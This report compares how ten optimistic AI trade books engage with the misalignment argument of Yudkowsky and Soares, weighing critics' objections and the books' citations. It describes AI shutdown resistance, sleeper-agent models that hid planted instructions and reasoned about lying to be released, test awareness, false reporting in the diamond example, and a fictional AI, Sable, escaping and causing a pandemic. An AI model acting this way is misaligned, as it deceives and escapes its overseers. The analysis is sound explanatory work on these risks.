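# How pro-AI trade books answer or avoid the misalignment argument, 2021–2026

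## What is the misalignment argument, and which optimist books are compared?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that differ from what its makers or users intended. A mild example is a chatbot that flatters its users because its training rewarded answers that people rated highly. The misalignment argument is that a sufficiently capable misaligned AI could permanently take control from humans or kill them.

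*From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Good thought such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". For decades this was speculation. In the 2000s Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reworked the idea with tools from decision theory. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought it to a wide readership.

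The best-known popular version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They conclude that if anyone builds AI far beyond human ability with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they want a worldwide halt to the attempt. Both are safety writers, meaning researchers or authors who work on or argue for reducing catastrophic AI risk. Optimist books, published over the same few years, are general-audience books whose main message is that AI's benefits will or can far outweigh its harms. A typical example is Zack Kass's *The Next Renaissance* (2026), which likens the arrival of AI to the European Renaissance.

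### The five premises

Yudkowsky and Soares spread their case over a book full of parables. MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay from the same institute, is more compact. The argument comes down to five premises:

1. Someone will build AI that outmatches humans at planning.
2. Training shapes what an AI system does without fixing precisely which goals it pursues.
3. Many different goals lead to the same dangerous subgoals.
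4. Tests on weaker systems may not show how stronger systems will act.
5. A failure at that level may be irreversible.

An optimistic author needs a good reason to reject only one of these premises. If nobody can build such a system, there is nothing to fear from it. If training gives a system the goals its builders intended, it won't have strange goals. If strange goals lead to harmless behaviour, it hardly matters which goals the system has. If tests on weak systems carry over to strong ones, engineers will catch the fault in time. If the failure is reversible, they can repair it afterwards.

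Because the premises about testing and irreversibility use the word "may," the five premises together support only the conclusion that a catastrophe *could* happen. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that it *will*, and MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively. Other people who take the danger seriously give different numbers. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has said 10% within twenty years and, on another occasion, more than 50%. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, gave a range from 10% to 90%. So an author who shows only that doom is uncertain has answered Yudkowsky and Soares's conclusion, but not the weaker argument that a catastrophe could happen.

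Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, so that a single system would be better at chemistry than any chemist and at warfare than any general. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) lists the reasons to expect that superintelligence will be built: some company executives openly plan to build it and stand to profit, AI that does AI research could speed up everything else, and no law of physics limits machine minds to the human level. MIRI adds a precedent from the board game Go, where AI went within about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest.

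The argument refers to "planning" rather than "intelligence" because planning involves goals. In MIRI's view, solving problems over a long stretch of time is essentially the same as behaving in a goal-directed way. For example, if an opponent blocks one line of attack, the chess program Stockfish finds another way to pursue a win, and we can explain this without assuming that it has feelings about winning. An AI that can run a large engineering project needs the same persistence, because otherwise the first obstacle would end the project.

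Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can't simply give an AI good goals, because they grow modern AI rather than craft it. A developer sets up billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and runs a fairly simple procedure that adjusts them for months, over trillions of words of text, to improve the system's score. The resulting system works, but nobody can look at 500 billion numbers and tell what it will do in a new situation. Kraus repeats their comparison with parents, who know how to make a baby but have hardly any idea how its DNA will turn into behaviour.

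Things can go wrong here in two ways. Outer misalignment means that the goal developers write into training is itself not what people want. Bostrom's example is a machine with orders to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Inner misalignment means that the system learns a goal different from the one its developers trained it on. Researchers produced a small case in 2022 with CoinRun, a video game in which they rewarded an AI for reaching a coin. The coin always sat at the end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the AI still ran to the end and mostly missed the coin. (Varying the coin's position during training cures this, which helps a developer who thinks of it beforehand.)

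MIRI considers inner misalignment the deeper problem, because choosing the perfect goal is premature when developers cannot reliably install any goal. Its favourite example is evolution. Natural selection favoured humans who ate well, but humans developed a liking for sugar and fat, which stopped serving them well once they invented junk food. The corresponding chapter of the book is titled "You Don't Get What You Train For", according to the book's *Resources for Chapter 4* page.

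The orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's term, is the claim that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. It answers the objection that a clever enough system would notice its goal was silly and pick a better one. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with tiny titanium cubes on the *Orthogonality* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A person who had to sell such cubes to feed a family could work out how to make a great many of them, and would not stop because cubes are boring. They then imagine a mind in which the same calculations drive the actions directly, with no family to feed. It could ace a written ethics exam and still go on making cubes. They add that the thesis is not a claim about how easy or hard it is to create an AI with a particular goal.

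**Instrumental convergence** is the claim that many different goals give a system the same subgoals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The *Instrumental Convergence* page of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, compares this to drivers who head for different places but nearly all stop for fuel. A machine that makes cubes or cures diseases will do less of either if someone switches it off or changes its goal. An AI could therefore be dangerous without malice. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AI systems do not care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

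Burden describes a result by Soares and colleagues that shows why an off switch isn't an easy remedy. Suppose a system acts to maximise a score, and its designers must decide what score a shutdown earns. If a shutdown earns less than the expected score from carrying on, the system has a reason to resist it, and if it earns more, the system has a reason to behave so badly that its overseers press the button. If the designers tune the score so that the system is indifferent to shutdown, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown in all but the best outcomes.

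Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to explain the trouble with tests in their online supplement, which a reader quotes in the discussion under *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*. You are thinking of making your co-worker Bob dictator of your country, so you first make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still beat him up, so you learn little about how he would behave with an army. Similarly, an AI that cannot seize power gains nothing by trying, whatever its goals are. Researchers might try to read its internal workings instead, but they would then depend on a theory of how those workings change as the AI grows more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory on an AI that could seize power.

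Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, makes this worse because the model's behaviour in tests becomes a weaker guide to its behaviour in use. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that steers people towards work on AI risk, includes an example in its reading list *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 seemed to realise that someone was testing it. MIRI also points to Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which models trained with secret instructions kept them hidden during evaluation and reasoned, clumsily, about when to lie so that the company would release them. The researchers had planted those instructions, so the experiment is evidence that concealment can get past a test, but it doesn't show how often concealment would arise unplanned.

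**Failing only once.** Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or shut down AI systems, for instance because copies are running on computers that nobody knows about. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that before this point an AI is too weak to kill everyone or resist a change to its goals, but that afterward it must never try, because it would succeed. They compare the step to launching a space probe, whose flaws show up when it is already out of reach. The ordinary way to make software safe is iterative deployment, which for AI means releasing it in steps and fixing problems as use reveals them. For example, when users trick a chatbot into giving forbidden answers, the company trains the next version to refuse. This method works only if people survive the failure and can still fix the AI.

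### What informed critics dispute

Kraus takes the danger seriously but denies that Yudkowsky and Soares have proved it. He thinks the risk depends on three questions they leave open: how hard it is to align a superintelligence (to get it to pursue what people intend), whether a misaligned one would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds one.

Kraus's main objection is to the analogies used to argue that alignment is difficult. AI developers pause training to check how it is going and add clever test cases, which no one did during natural selection. They also have to sell useful products and obey laws such as the EU's AI Act. MIRI concedes that machine learning is much less random than evolution, but insists that both find minimal, simple solutions first and build on them. That seems a fair reason to expect some inner misalignment, but it is a weak basis for confidence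 that none of the developers' extra tools will help. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, by a working alignment researcher, makes a similar objection to the engineering comparisons. Yudkowsky and Soares write about reactors and spacecraft that failed, but leave out the many reactors that worked and the spacecraft that came home.

Kraus's strongest reason for hope is that people could use AI to help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to find the solution "would itself be too smart, too dangerous", and that humans could not tell a right solution from a wrong one. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a middle stage, in which systems are clever enough to contribute and still well-behaved enough to use. I think most readers would too, since Yudkowsky and Soares rule that stage out by assertion.

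The orthogonality thesis has also drawn objections. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who has done safety research at OpenAI, writes in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post with the same title as the book, that he does not know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities "in the sense that will matter in practice". In a comment, he explains that the human version of the thesis would be that a PhD makes nobody less likely to become a Nazi, and that he doubts the strong forms. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects more sharply that people defend the modest claim that a brilliant mind with terrible goals is possible, then argue as if they had shown that intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, and therefore that alignment is extremely unlikely to succeed.

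The slide is a fault where it happens. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that orthogonality does not establish how hard any goal is to instil, so the argument depends on the premise about training, and evidence about training would settle the matter. Rejecting orthogonality does not automatically help the optimist. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* objects that beliefs and values cannot be cleanly separated, and that growing intelligence pulls values towards the so-called instrumental drives, such as self-preservation.

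Burden instead questions whether a superintelligence would act to maximise a score, as instrumental convergence assumes. Humans, the most generally intelligent species known, do not obviously work that way. If advanced AI is similarly inconsistent, the shutdown result is somewhat weaker, though even an imperfect maximiser could predict that being switched off would interfere with its work.

Kraus questions whether a misaligned AI would win, pointing out that intelligence is not the same as power. Yudkowsky and Soares tell a story about an AI, Sable, that steals its own weights, starts a pandemic and builds microscopic self-replicating factories. Kraus sees a way to stop it at each step, through tighter security at AI companies and biology labs or cheap language models that watch the stronger system's outputs around the clock. There might also be billions of other capable AI agents with reasons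 to oppose it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those agents to collude with one another and shut humans out. Aaronson is skeptical of the self-replicating factories because he suspects the story skips practical bottlenecks. MIRI concedes that a mind thinking 10,000 times faster than people would still have to wait for its experiments, but expects it to need far fewer of them.

Kraus thinks the early part of the story assumes a world that pays too little attention to AI's dangers. Sable, the story's AI, finishes training able to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, yet its developer does no real safety testing and no government has meaningful AI rules. Kraus calls such assumptions unrealistic today and even less plausible in a world with AI as capable as Sable. Anthropic already tests its models for deception, and the EU has its AI Act. These facts count against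 the details of the story, but its premise about testing raises the question of whether the tests are good enough.

The most developed objection concerns continuity. *A non-review* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares see a sharp line between ordinary AI and superintelligence, whereas the evidence shows steady growth, with different skills passing the human level at different times. If so, failures should appear early and grow in size, and people would have many chances to learn from them. One supporter of this view, commenting under the essay, cites measurements by the evaluation group METR showing that the length of tasks AI could complete was roughly quadrupling each year. Growth that fast can still be smooth, but it leaves researchers less time to study each generation.

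Even smooth progress may not be enough. Another participant in the same discussion describes two thresholds: X is the level of ability above which an AI that hides its aims can reliably stay undetected, and Y is the level at which AI systems could take over. If Y is far above X, researchers can study only the clumsy deceivers below X, and their methods have to keep working all the way up to Y. If X is above Y, deceivers give themselves away while people can still act, and the optimist is right. Progress could be steady in either case. The participant doesn't estimate either threshold, but the disagreement seems to depend more on where the thresholds lie than on how fast or smooth progress is.

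Another objection is that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they can dismiss any good result as coming from before the dangerous threshold. One sympathiser in the discussion did name results that would shift expectations: near-zero failure rates on today's safety tests, or a full human understanding of GPT-2 Small, a tiny and long-obsolete language model. But the sympathiser added that probably neither would change their overall view.

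These critics mostly don't challenge the premise that someone will build such AI. *A non-review* even agrees that AI systems used throughout the economy could cause an extinction-level event if they all turned malicious at once. Aaronson, despite his doubts, wants governments to be much more cautious.

### The ten books

This report compares ten trade books (books sold to general readers) published between 2021 and 2026. Each has a hopeful main message and devotes at least some pages to AI's future, which excludes pure how-to guides. The report also excludes essays, manifestos and podcasts, however influential, because a book gives its author room to answer an objection. The list does not include every book that meets these criteria.

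Many of the authors have worked in the technology industry. Jeff Hawkins co-founded the handheld-computer maker Palm before turning to brain research. Kai-Fu Lee ran Google's business in China; his co-author, Chen Qiufan, writes science fiction. Ray Kurzweil is an inventor and futurist whom Burden counts among the optimists of the field's early, speculative period. Reid Hoffman, who wrote with the journalist Greg Beato, co-founded LinkedIn and invests in AI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas leads research at Google. Peter Diamandis founded the XPRIZE competitions and has written several books with the journalist Steven Kotler. Ethan Mollick teaches at the Wharton business school. In *The Next Renaissance*, Kass (2026) recounts joining OpenAI in 2021 as one of its first hundred employees and running its sales through the launch of ChatGPT.

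Two books are borderline cases. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, wrote *Genesis* with Eric Schmidt, once head of Google, and Craig Mundie, once a senior Microsoft executive. It has "hope" in its subtitle, but much of it concerns whether people can keep AI under human direction. *Mastering AI*, by the Fortune journalist Jeremy Kahn, has "survival guide" in its subtitle and spends much of its length on harms. Both belong here because their authors still hold that the benefits can outweigh the harms if people act well, and because leaving out the most worried optimists would make optimists look more careless than they are.

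| Book | Author | Year | Thesis in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Thousand Brains* | Hawkins | 2021 | The brain's cortex works as thousands of small modelling units, and machines on that plan can be intelligent without human drives. |
| *AI 2041* | Lee and Chen | 2021 | Ten stories with commentary: AI will transform daily life within twenty years, and people can steer it to good ends. |
| *Co-Intelligence* | Mollick | 2024 | People do best by learning to work with AI as a colleague, tutor and coach. |
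| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | Kurzweil | 2024 | AI reaches the human level by 2029, and by 2045 people will have merged with it. |
| *Mastering AI* (borderline) | Kahn | 2024 | AI can bring great gains if governments, companies and users handle its many dangers well. |
| *Genesis* (borderline) | Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie | 2024 | AI could bring discovery and abundance, provided that humans keep their dignity and their say. |
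| *Superagency* | Hoffman and Beato | 2025 | Wide access to AI gives individuals more power over their own lives. |
| *What Is Intelligence?* | Agüera y Arcas | 2025 | Intelligence is a kind of computation that runs through all life, and AI continues it. |
| *The Next Renaissance* | Kass | 2026 | AI multiplies human intelligence and can bring a cultural and economic rebirth. |
| *We Are as Gods* | Diamandis and Kotler | 2026 | Fast-improving technologies, AI among them, are creating abundance that people must learn to handle. |

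Hawkins, Lee and Chen published before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and most of the others published before Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025, so they cannot be faulted for not answering it. But the premises of the misalignment argument were in print long before. By 2021 an optimistic author could have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) and *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, all of which Kraus lists as forerunners.

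### The test for each book

The comparison covers which of the five premises each author states, whether the author states them correctly, and what reasons the author gives against them. An author *engages* with the argument by stating a premise accurately and giving a reason against it, and *sidesteps* the argument by leaving the premises unanswered. Someone who writes that AI improves gradually, so dangerous flaws will show while they are still small, engages with the premise about testing. Pointing out that people once feared electricity too sidesteps all five premises. Accuracy matters because the premises are easy to distort. For example, an author who explains that machines feel no hatred is answering a claim that safety writers do not make.

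Whether an author engages with the misalignment argument does not determine whether the author's conclusion is true. The same standard applies to safety writers' replies. Pointing out that an optimist has invested in AI companies, for example, gives no reason to believe any of the argument's premises.

Kass's introduction shows why the test needs the whole book. He attributes much of the public's gloom to negativity bias, the habit of giving threats more weight than opportunities, and to a preference for the familiar. He may well be right about these biases, but that would not be a reason to reject any of the five premises. Kirkus Reviews calls the book "guardedly optimistic" and Kass forthright about some of the risks. His chapter on the costs of AI opens with a section on misaligned superintelligence, and a reason against a premise would have to appear there.

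## Which alignment researchers do the books cite, and did those researchers answer?

The alignment thinkers confirmed to be named in the optimists' books are Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Mollick credits Bostrom with the paperclip thought experiment, and *Genesis* refers to both men. Safety writers have reviewed at least three of the ten books, but neither Bostrom nor Yudkowsky wrote those reviews.

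The optimists sometimes name a researcher without explaining what the researcher thinks, cite a line of research without naming anyone who works on it, or set out the misalignment argument without mentioning anyone who made it.

### Names, works and arguments

According to Peter McCluskey's *Book review* of *Genesis* on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety writers publish, Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie refer to Bostrom and Yudkowsky without criticising them. McCluskey thinks this makes the book somewhat important, because Kissinger's reputation will lead some political and military leaders to take the danger more seriously. But he also finds the book frustratingly vague. *Genesis* says that humans might become extinct, yet McCluskey found only weak hints about which considerations matter, and he could hardly tell whether the writers think extinction would be worse than the end of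 democracy. If he is right, *Genesis* tells readers whom to read on the subject but may leave them unable to explain why a machine would harm anyone.

In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a Time article adapted from his book, Kurzweil (2024) describes a research programme called "eliciting latent knowledge" but names nobody who works on it. Paul Christiano and colleagues at the non-profit Alignment Research Center set out the problem in 2021 with the example of an AI that guards a diamond. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and rigs the camera so the screen still shows it in place. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, but if its training rewarded answers that satisfied people watching the screen, it may report that the diamond is safe. The researchers want a way to train the AI to report what it has worked out.

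Kurzweil summarizes the research briefly and accurately. He says it aims for an AI that gives people all the relevant information it has, instead of telling them what it thinks they want to hear, and he expects the risk of AIs telling people what they want to hear to grow as systems become more powerful. He calls the research promising, but nobody would need it if questions and tests already revealed what an AI was going to do. The citation therefore supports the premise that tests may mislead, and offers only the prospect of a solution.

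His other citation is to the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference he attended. He picks out two principles about transparency. One is that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, and the other is that any AI involved in a court's decision should provide an explanation that a competent human can check. Kurzweil sees their influence in the voluntary commitments that leading technology companies made in July 2023 and in President Biden's executive order later that year. But these principles are goals, and they don't supply a way to find out why an AI failed. Kurzweil partly concedes this when he writes that people won't be able to fully understand most decisions of a superintelligent AI, whatever explanations it gives.

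Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Nearer* has a twenty-page chapter titled "Peril" and nearly ninety pages of endnotes, so he may credit researchers whom the article doesn't name.

Hawkins names no alignment researcher and cites no work on alignment in the chapter of *A Thousand Brains* on the existential risks of machine intelligence. He attributes the worry to unnamed technologists, scientists, philosophers, institutes, and think tanks. Richard Dawkins, who wrote the foreword, says that some of the people who fear superintelligent machines are friends of his and of Hawkins, but doesn't name them either. The only author Hawkins mentions in the chapter is Goethe, whose sorcerer's apprentice enchants a broom to fetch water and then can't stop it. The 23 papers and lectures that Hawkins recommends at the back of the book are all about neuroscience.

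Yet Hawkins engages with the misalignment argument more directly than Kurzweil's article does, spending ten pages on it. He explains that a machine might treat an order to stop as an obstacle to its first order, then argues that such a machine and a successful takeover are both unlikely. A book can answer the argument without naming any researchers, and the quality of its answer depends on its reasons rather than its citations.

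Leaving out the researchers' names makes it harder for readers to judge the argument. Hawkins asks why anyone would design a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones. Safety writers reply that nobody has to design this, because of instrumental convergence: a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to resist having that goal changed. A reader who had Bostrom's name could look up that reply and decide who was right, but Hawkins's readers have to trust that he chose the best version of the case against him.

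In *The Techno-Humanist Compass*, the introduction to *Superagency*, Hoffman also leaves his opponents unnamed. He writes that "some" AI developers fear extinction, and that "many researchers" expect AI to act on its own, very capably, in ways that don't match human values or intentions. That is a fair summary of what safety writers believe. The only adversaries the introduction names are fictional machines, namely HAL, the Borg and the Terminator. He and Beato later sort everyone in the debate into Doomers, Gloomers, Zoomers and Bloomers. The Doomers fear that misaligned superintelligence might destroy humanity. Such labels are convenient for describing moods, but they make it harder to see that two people in the same camp may have different arguments.

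The trade-book format probably doesn't explain how little these books cite alignment researchers, because their authors quote other people freely. Hoffman quotes more than a hundred words of Socrates on the faults of writing. Kass builds his introduction around the economist John Maynard Keynes, who in 1930 foresaw an age of plenty, and mentions no alignment researcher there. The introduction's four endnotes cite figures on pessimism, poverty, literacy and death rates. Kass does list "Alignment and Safety" among four conditions for his renaissance, along with access to resources, explainability and governance, so he treats alignment as something people have to achieve.

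### Who invented the paperclip machine?

Near the start of "Aligning the Alien", the second chapter of *Co-Intelligence*, Mollick credits Bostrom with the "paperclip maximizer", a machine that turns the Earth into paperclips. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Book Review (mini): Co-Intelligence by Ethan Mollick* objects that Yudkowsky came up with the idea.

Both men's claims to the paperclip example date back to 2003. Bostrom published *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that year, which describes a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Yudkowsky appears to have written about an AI devoted to making endless paperclips in the same year, on a mailing list for people interested in future technology. They moved in the same small circle, and publication dates can't show which of them first mentioned the idea to the other. Mollick has good grounds for crediting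 Bostrom, who put the example into the academic literature and later into a bestseller, but the commenter may still be right about who thought of it.

The dispute matters because the two men meant different things. In the popular version of the paperclip example, which people usually credit to Bostrom, the machine obeys a foolish order far too thoroughly. This is outer misalignment. Yudkowsky has since explained that he meant a case where training goes wrong and the AI ends up valuing some tiny, pointless shape that might happen to look like a paperclip. This is inner misalignment, because nobody asked for the shapes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses titanium cubes to make much the same point.

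An optimist who knows only the popular version of the paperclip story will answer only that version. For example, an author might say that no company would give such a foolish order, or that people could then order the machine to stop. Both are reasonable replies to the problem of a badly worded instruction, but neither helps if the machine never adopted the instruction as its goal. Hawkins calls the paperclips a "commonly discussed illustration", credits nobody, and describes only the machine that people ask to make them.

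### The citations, book by book

The table lists what each author cites, which of the five premises the citation bears on, and whether a safety writer replied to the book directly. Premises that an author states without citing anyone are marked in the fourth column. "Not established" means the evidence doesn't settle the point, which is different from "none".

| Book | Alignment researchers named | Alignment work or idea cited | Premise concerned | Direct reply by a safety writer |
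|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Thousand Brains* | None in the chapter on AI risk | None; paperclip example without credit | Planning, training, subgoals and irreversibility, all without citation | Yes: Steven Byrnes, a long review |
| *AI 2041* | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| *Co-Intelligence* | Bostrom | Paperclip thought experiment | Training and subgoals | Yes: a short review on LessWrong |
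| *The Singularity Is Nearer* | None in the Time adaptation; otherwise not established | Eliciting latent knowledge; Asilomar principles; further methods not established | Testing | Not established |
| *Mastering AI* | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| *Genesis* | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Not established | Not established | Yes: McCluskey's review |
| *Superagency* | None in the introduction; otherwise not established | None in the introduction; otherwise not established | Planning and training, without citation | Not established |
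| *What Is Intelligence?* | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| *The Next Renaissance* | None in the introduction; otherwise not established | None in the introduction; otherwise not established | Not established | Not established |
| *We Are as Gods* | None in the opening pages; otherwise not established | None in the opening pages; otherwise not established | Not established | Not established |

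The table has too many open cells to support the charge that optimists as a group ignore alignment research. Three rows are entirely open, including Kahn's, and it would be surprising if he named no alignment researchers, given his book's attention to harms. An introduction is also a poor place to look for technical sources, because authors normally save them for the chapter on risks. In *We Are as Gods*, that is probably the sixth chapter, "The Dark Side of Abundance".

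Five authors or teams have a treatment of alignment that is at least partly visible: Hawkins; Mollick; Kurzweil; Hoffman and Beato; and Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt (*Genesis*). Of these, Hawkins argues hardest against the danger and cites the least. The team that names both Bostrom and Yudkowsky shares their worry. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but they show that the number of citations is a bad measure of how seriously an author has answered the argument.

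### Whom the optimists quote instead

Diamandis and Kotler open *We Are as Gods* (2026) with two pages of quotations about abundance from nine technology leaders: Jensen Huang of Nvidia, the investors Vinod Khosla, Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Tim Cook of Apple, Eric Schmidt and Bill Gates. Musk predicts a future without poverty, in which everyone has everything they want. Altman says superintelligence would make it possible to "massively increase abundance and prosperity".

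Some of these people are well placed to know what AI companies intend to build, so the quotations are some evidence. Altman, who heads a leading AI company, talks about what superintelligence will do for people, which supports the premise that someone will build such powerful AI. Neither his remark nor any of the other eight quotations gives a reason to think that people could control such a system, and several of the eight are about technology in general.

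On their opening pages, Diamandis and Kotler also show only one side of the speakers' own views, quoting their hopes for AI but not their alarm. In May 2023 Altman and Gates signed a one-sentence public statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and Musk has warned of the same danger for years. Schmidt co-wrote *Genesis*, which has passages on extinction.

In their first chapter, Diamandis and Kotler cite scholars to explain why people feel gloomy. They use the cognitive scientist Dedre Gentner's work on analogy to argue that people struggle to make sense of technology they can't compare to anything, and they cite Carl Jung on the myths that fill the gap. They mention the fear that AI threatens "our very survival" as something newspaper headlines emphasise, alongside fears that video games rot the mind. Gentner studied how people understand unfamiliar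 things, such as an atom. Her results may well help explain public anxiety, but they have no bearing on whether the safety writers are right.

Several of the ten books' authors also recommend one another. Kurzweil, Schmidt and Hoffman all praise *We Are as Gods* in its front pages. Diamandis, in turn, calls Kurzweil "the greatest oracle of our digital age" on the jacket of *The Singularity Is Nearer*. The two books and their endorsements also share some phrases. Diamandis describes Kurzweil's book as a "survival guide" that will help readers surf the tsunami of change. *We Are as Gods* is subtitled *A Survival Guide for the Age of Abundance*, its fifth chapter is "Surfing the Tsunami", and Kurzweil's endorsement calls it "more than a survival guide". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, also praises Kurzweil's book. He founded Inflection AI with Hoffman and others in 2022.

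*We Are as Gods* prints sixteen testimonials to abundance or to the book before its first chapter, and none is from someone who works on alignment. The people who praise it do include someone with worries about AI, Mo Gawdat, a former Google executive who wrote *Scary Smart*. Publishers have always collected praise from an author's friends, and they do it for safety writers too, so the endorsements don't show that there is a conspiracy or that the books are wrong. But buyers see the praise as soon as they open the book, while the replies from safety writers are on forums that most buyers have never heard of.

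### Replies from safety writers

Two of the three known replies are more reviews than rebuttals, and the books they cover contain little counterargument to rebut. In his review of *Genesis*, McCluskey agrees with Kissinger, Schmidt and Mundie that AI is a big deal, but complains that they are vague and that their picture of current AI is several years out of date. He blames the dated picture partly on the long delay before publication. Kissinger died a year before the book came out, so he could not have replied to its critics. The other reviewer, writing briefly about *Co-Intelligence*, recommends it to people with little experience of AI and objects mainly to Mollick's reasons for not spending more time on the threat to humanity. It is not established whether Mollick, Schmidt or Mundie ever responded.

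Safety writers can answer the other seven without naming them, just as Hawkins can answer Bostrom without naming him. Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement deals with common objections, and many of the optimist books' arguments are of this kind. General answers save time, but they work less well when an author's reasons are unusual. Hawkins, for instance, bases his case on his own theory of the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Readers can't learn from a page about paperclips or titanium cubes whether that theory makes intelligent machines safe.

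Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like AI, does address Hawkins's theory in his review. He accepts much of what Hawkins says about the brain but argues that nobody yet knows how to build the part that would give a brain-like machine safe goals. His reply is the most useful of the three because the two agree on much of the neuroscience, which leaves a fairly small disagreement for them to examine.

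Byrnes also took the argument to Hawkins's own readers. In *My "Thousand Brains" book review*, a thread on the forum of Numenta, the company where Hawkins leads brain research, he asked for feedback on any part of the review. The first person to reply dismissed the section on danger as "Fear, Uncertainty, Doubt". Others were more receptive. One granted that making such an AI safe could be hard, and another called a robot whose goal is to do whatever its owner wants "something of a holy grail".

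It is unclear whether Hawkins took part in the discussion. One participant, trying to work out why he "probably" sees no problem, guessed that he pictures a machine that makes predictions only when a person asks for them. That guess suggests that Hawkins hadn't yet answered there himself.

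## Is an intelligent machine harmless unless someone gives it drives?

Hawkins thinks an intelligent machine is harmless unless someone gives it drives. In *A Thousand Brains*, he says the arguments for existential risk "are being made without any understanding of what intelligence is". He then tries to dispel the worry with his own theory of intelligence.

### Hawkins's case

In that theory, intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, and the neocortex does the learning. Hawkins compares the model to a paper map, which can show the way to the library but has no wish to go there. Wishes come from older parts of the brain, which evolved drives such as hunger, fear and lust because animals that had them left more offspring. An engineer who copied only the neocortex would get a machine that understands the world but wants nothing. In the foreword, Dawkins concludes that a machine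 without an old brain would have no reason to want to survive.

This first step is close to the orthogonality thesis, which alarms safety writers because an intelligent machine's goal might be terrible. Hawkins finds his version comforting because in it the machine starts with no goal.

Second, Hawkins expects engineers to build safeguards into intelligent machines as standard practice. A modern car, for example, responds to the driver's pedals until it detects an obstacle, then overrides them and brakes.

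Third, Hawkins argues that goal misalignment depends on two improbable things. One is a machine that accepts its first request and ignores all later ones. He thinks this is as likely as a self-driving car that accepts a destination, then refuses to stop, locks its doors and disconnects the brake pedal. The other is a machine that can command enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which would mean controlling most of the world's communications, production and transport. He also considers blackmail, for example by a machine that controls nuclear weapons and threatens to use them. He replies that societies already require more than one person to launch a missile, to guard against people who might do this, and that they should be as careful with machines.

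Hawkins also rejects the intelligence explosion. He argues that most knowledge comes from contact with the world, so a machine that thought a million times faster than a cosmologist would still have to wait for someone to build the telescope. He makes an exception for fields like mathematics. He goes further, arguing that no machine could surpass people in every field, because no machine can be everywhere and do everything. That is hard to reconcile with his previous chapter, where he explains that engineers could train one construction robot for years and then copy what it had learned into a dozen others. The misalignment argument also requires only a machine that can outplan the people trying to stop it, not one that knows the architecture of every city. Hawkins's point about experiments is still a good reason to expect slower progress than the most dramatic stories suggest.

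Hawkins discusses at length the counterargument that perhaps we can't trust our own sense of security, since Indigenous peoples also felt secure until invaders arrived with better weapons. He answers that intelligence wasn't to blame, because the invaders acted from greed and a desire for dominance, which are old-brain drives. He adds that introduced diseases killed more people than the invaders did.

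But the bacteria and viruses had no greed or desire for dominance either, so a catastrophe doesn't require human-like drives. Hawkins would agree, since he considers self-replication a far greater threat than intelligence. His case depends on the claim that machines will not copy themselves or develop goals of their own unless people "go to great lengths" to make them do so. Byrnes disputes that claim.

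### The planner and the judge

Byrnes accepts most of Hawkins's theory of the brain. He thinks neuroscientists have good reason to object to the division into old and new brain, because birds and reptiles have a structure closely related to the neocortex. He prefers to speak of a learning system that starts out knowing nothing and a second system that steers it, but he still finds Hawkins right in spirit. He takes seriously the idea that the neocortex runs one fairly simple learning algorithm that people could copy within decades, and he agrees that goals are separate from intelligence.

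They disagree about what happens when somebody wants to use the machine. Hawkins imagines robots that build a settlement on Mars, and they need goals so that they don't lie around in the sun all day. He illustrates how the brain handles goals with an imaginary conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain says it is hungry, and the neocortex calmly lists two places with food, one of them across a field where tigers live. The old brain reacts to the word "tiger" with a burst of chemicals that in effect orders the neocortex to drop that plan.

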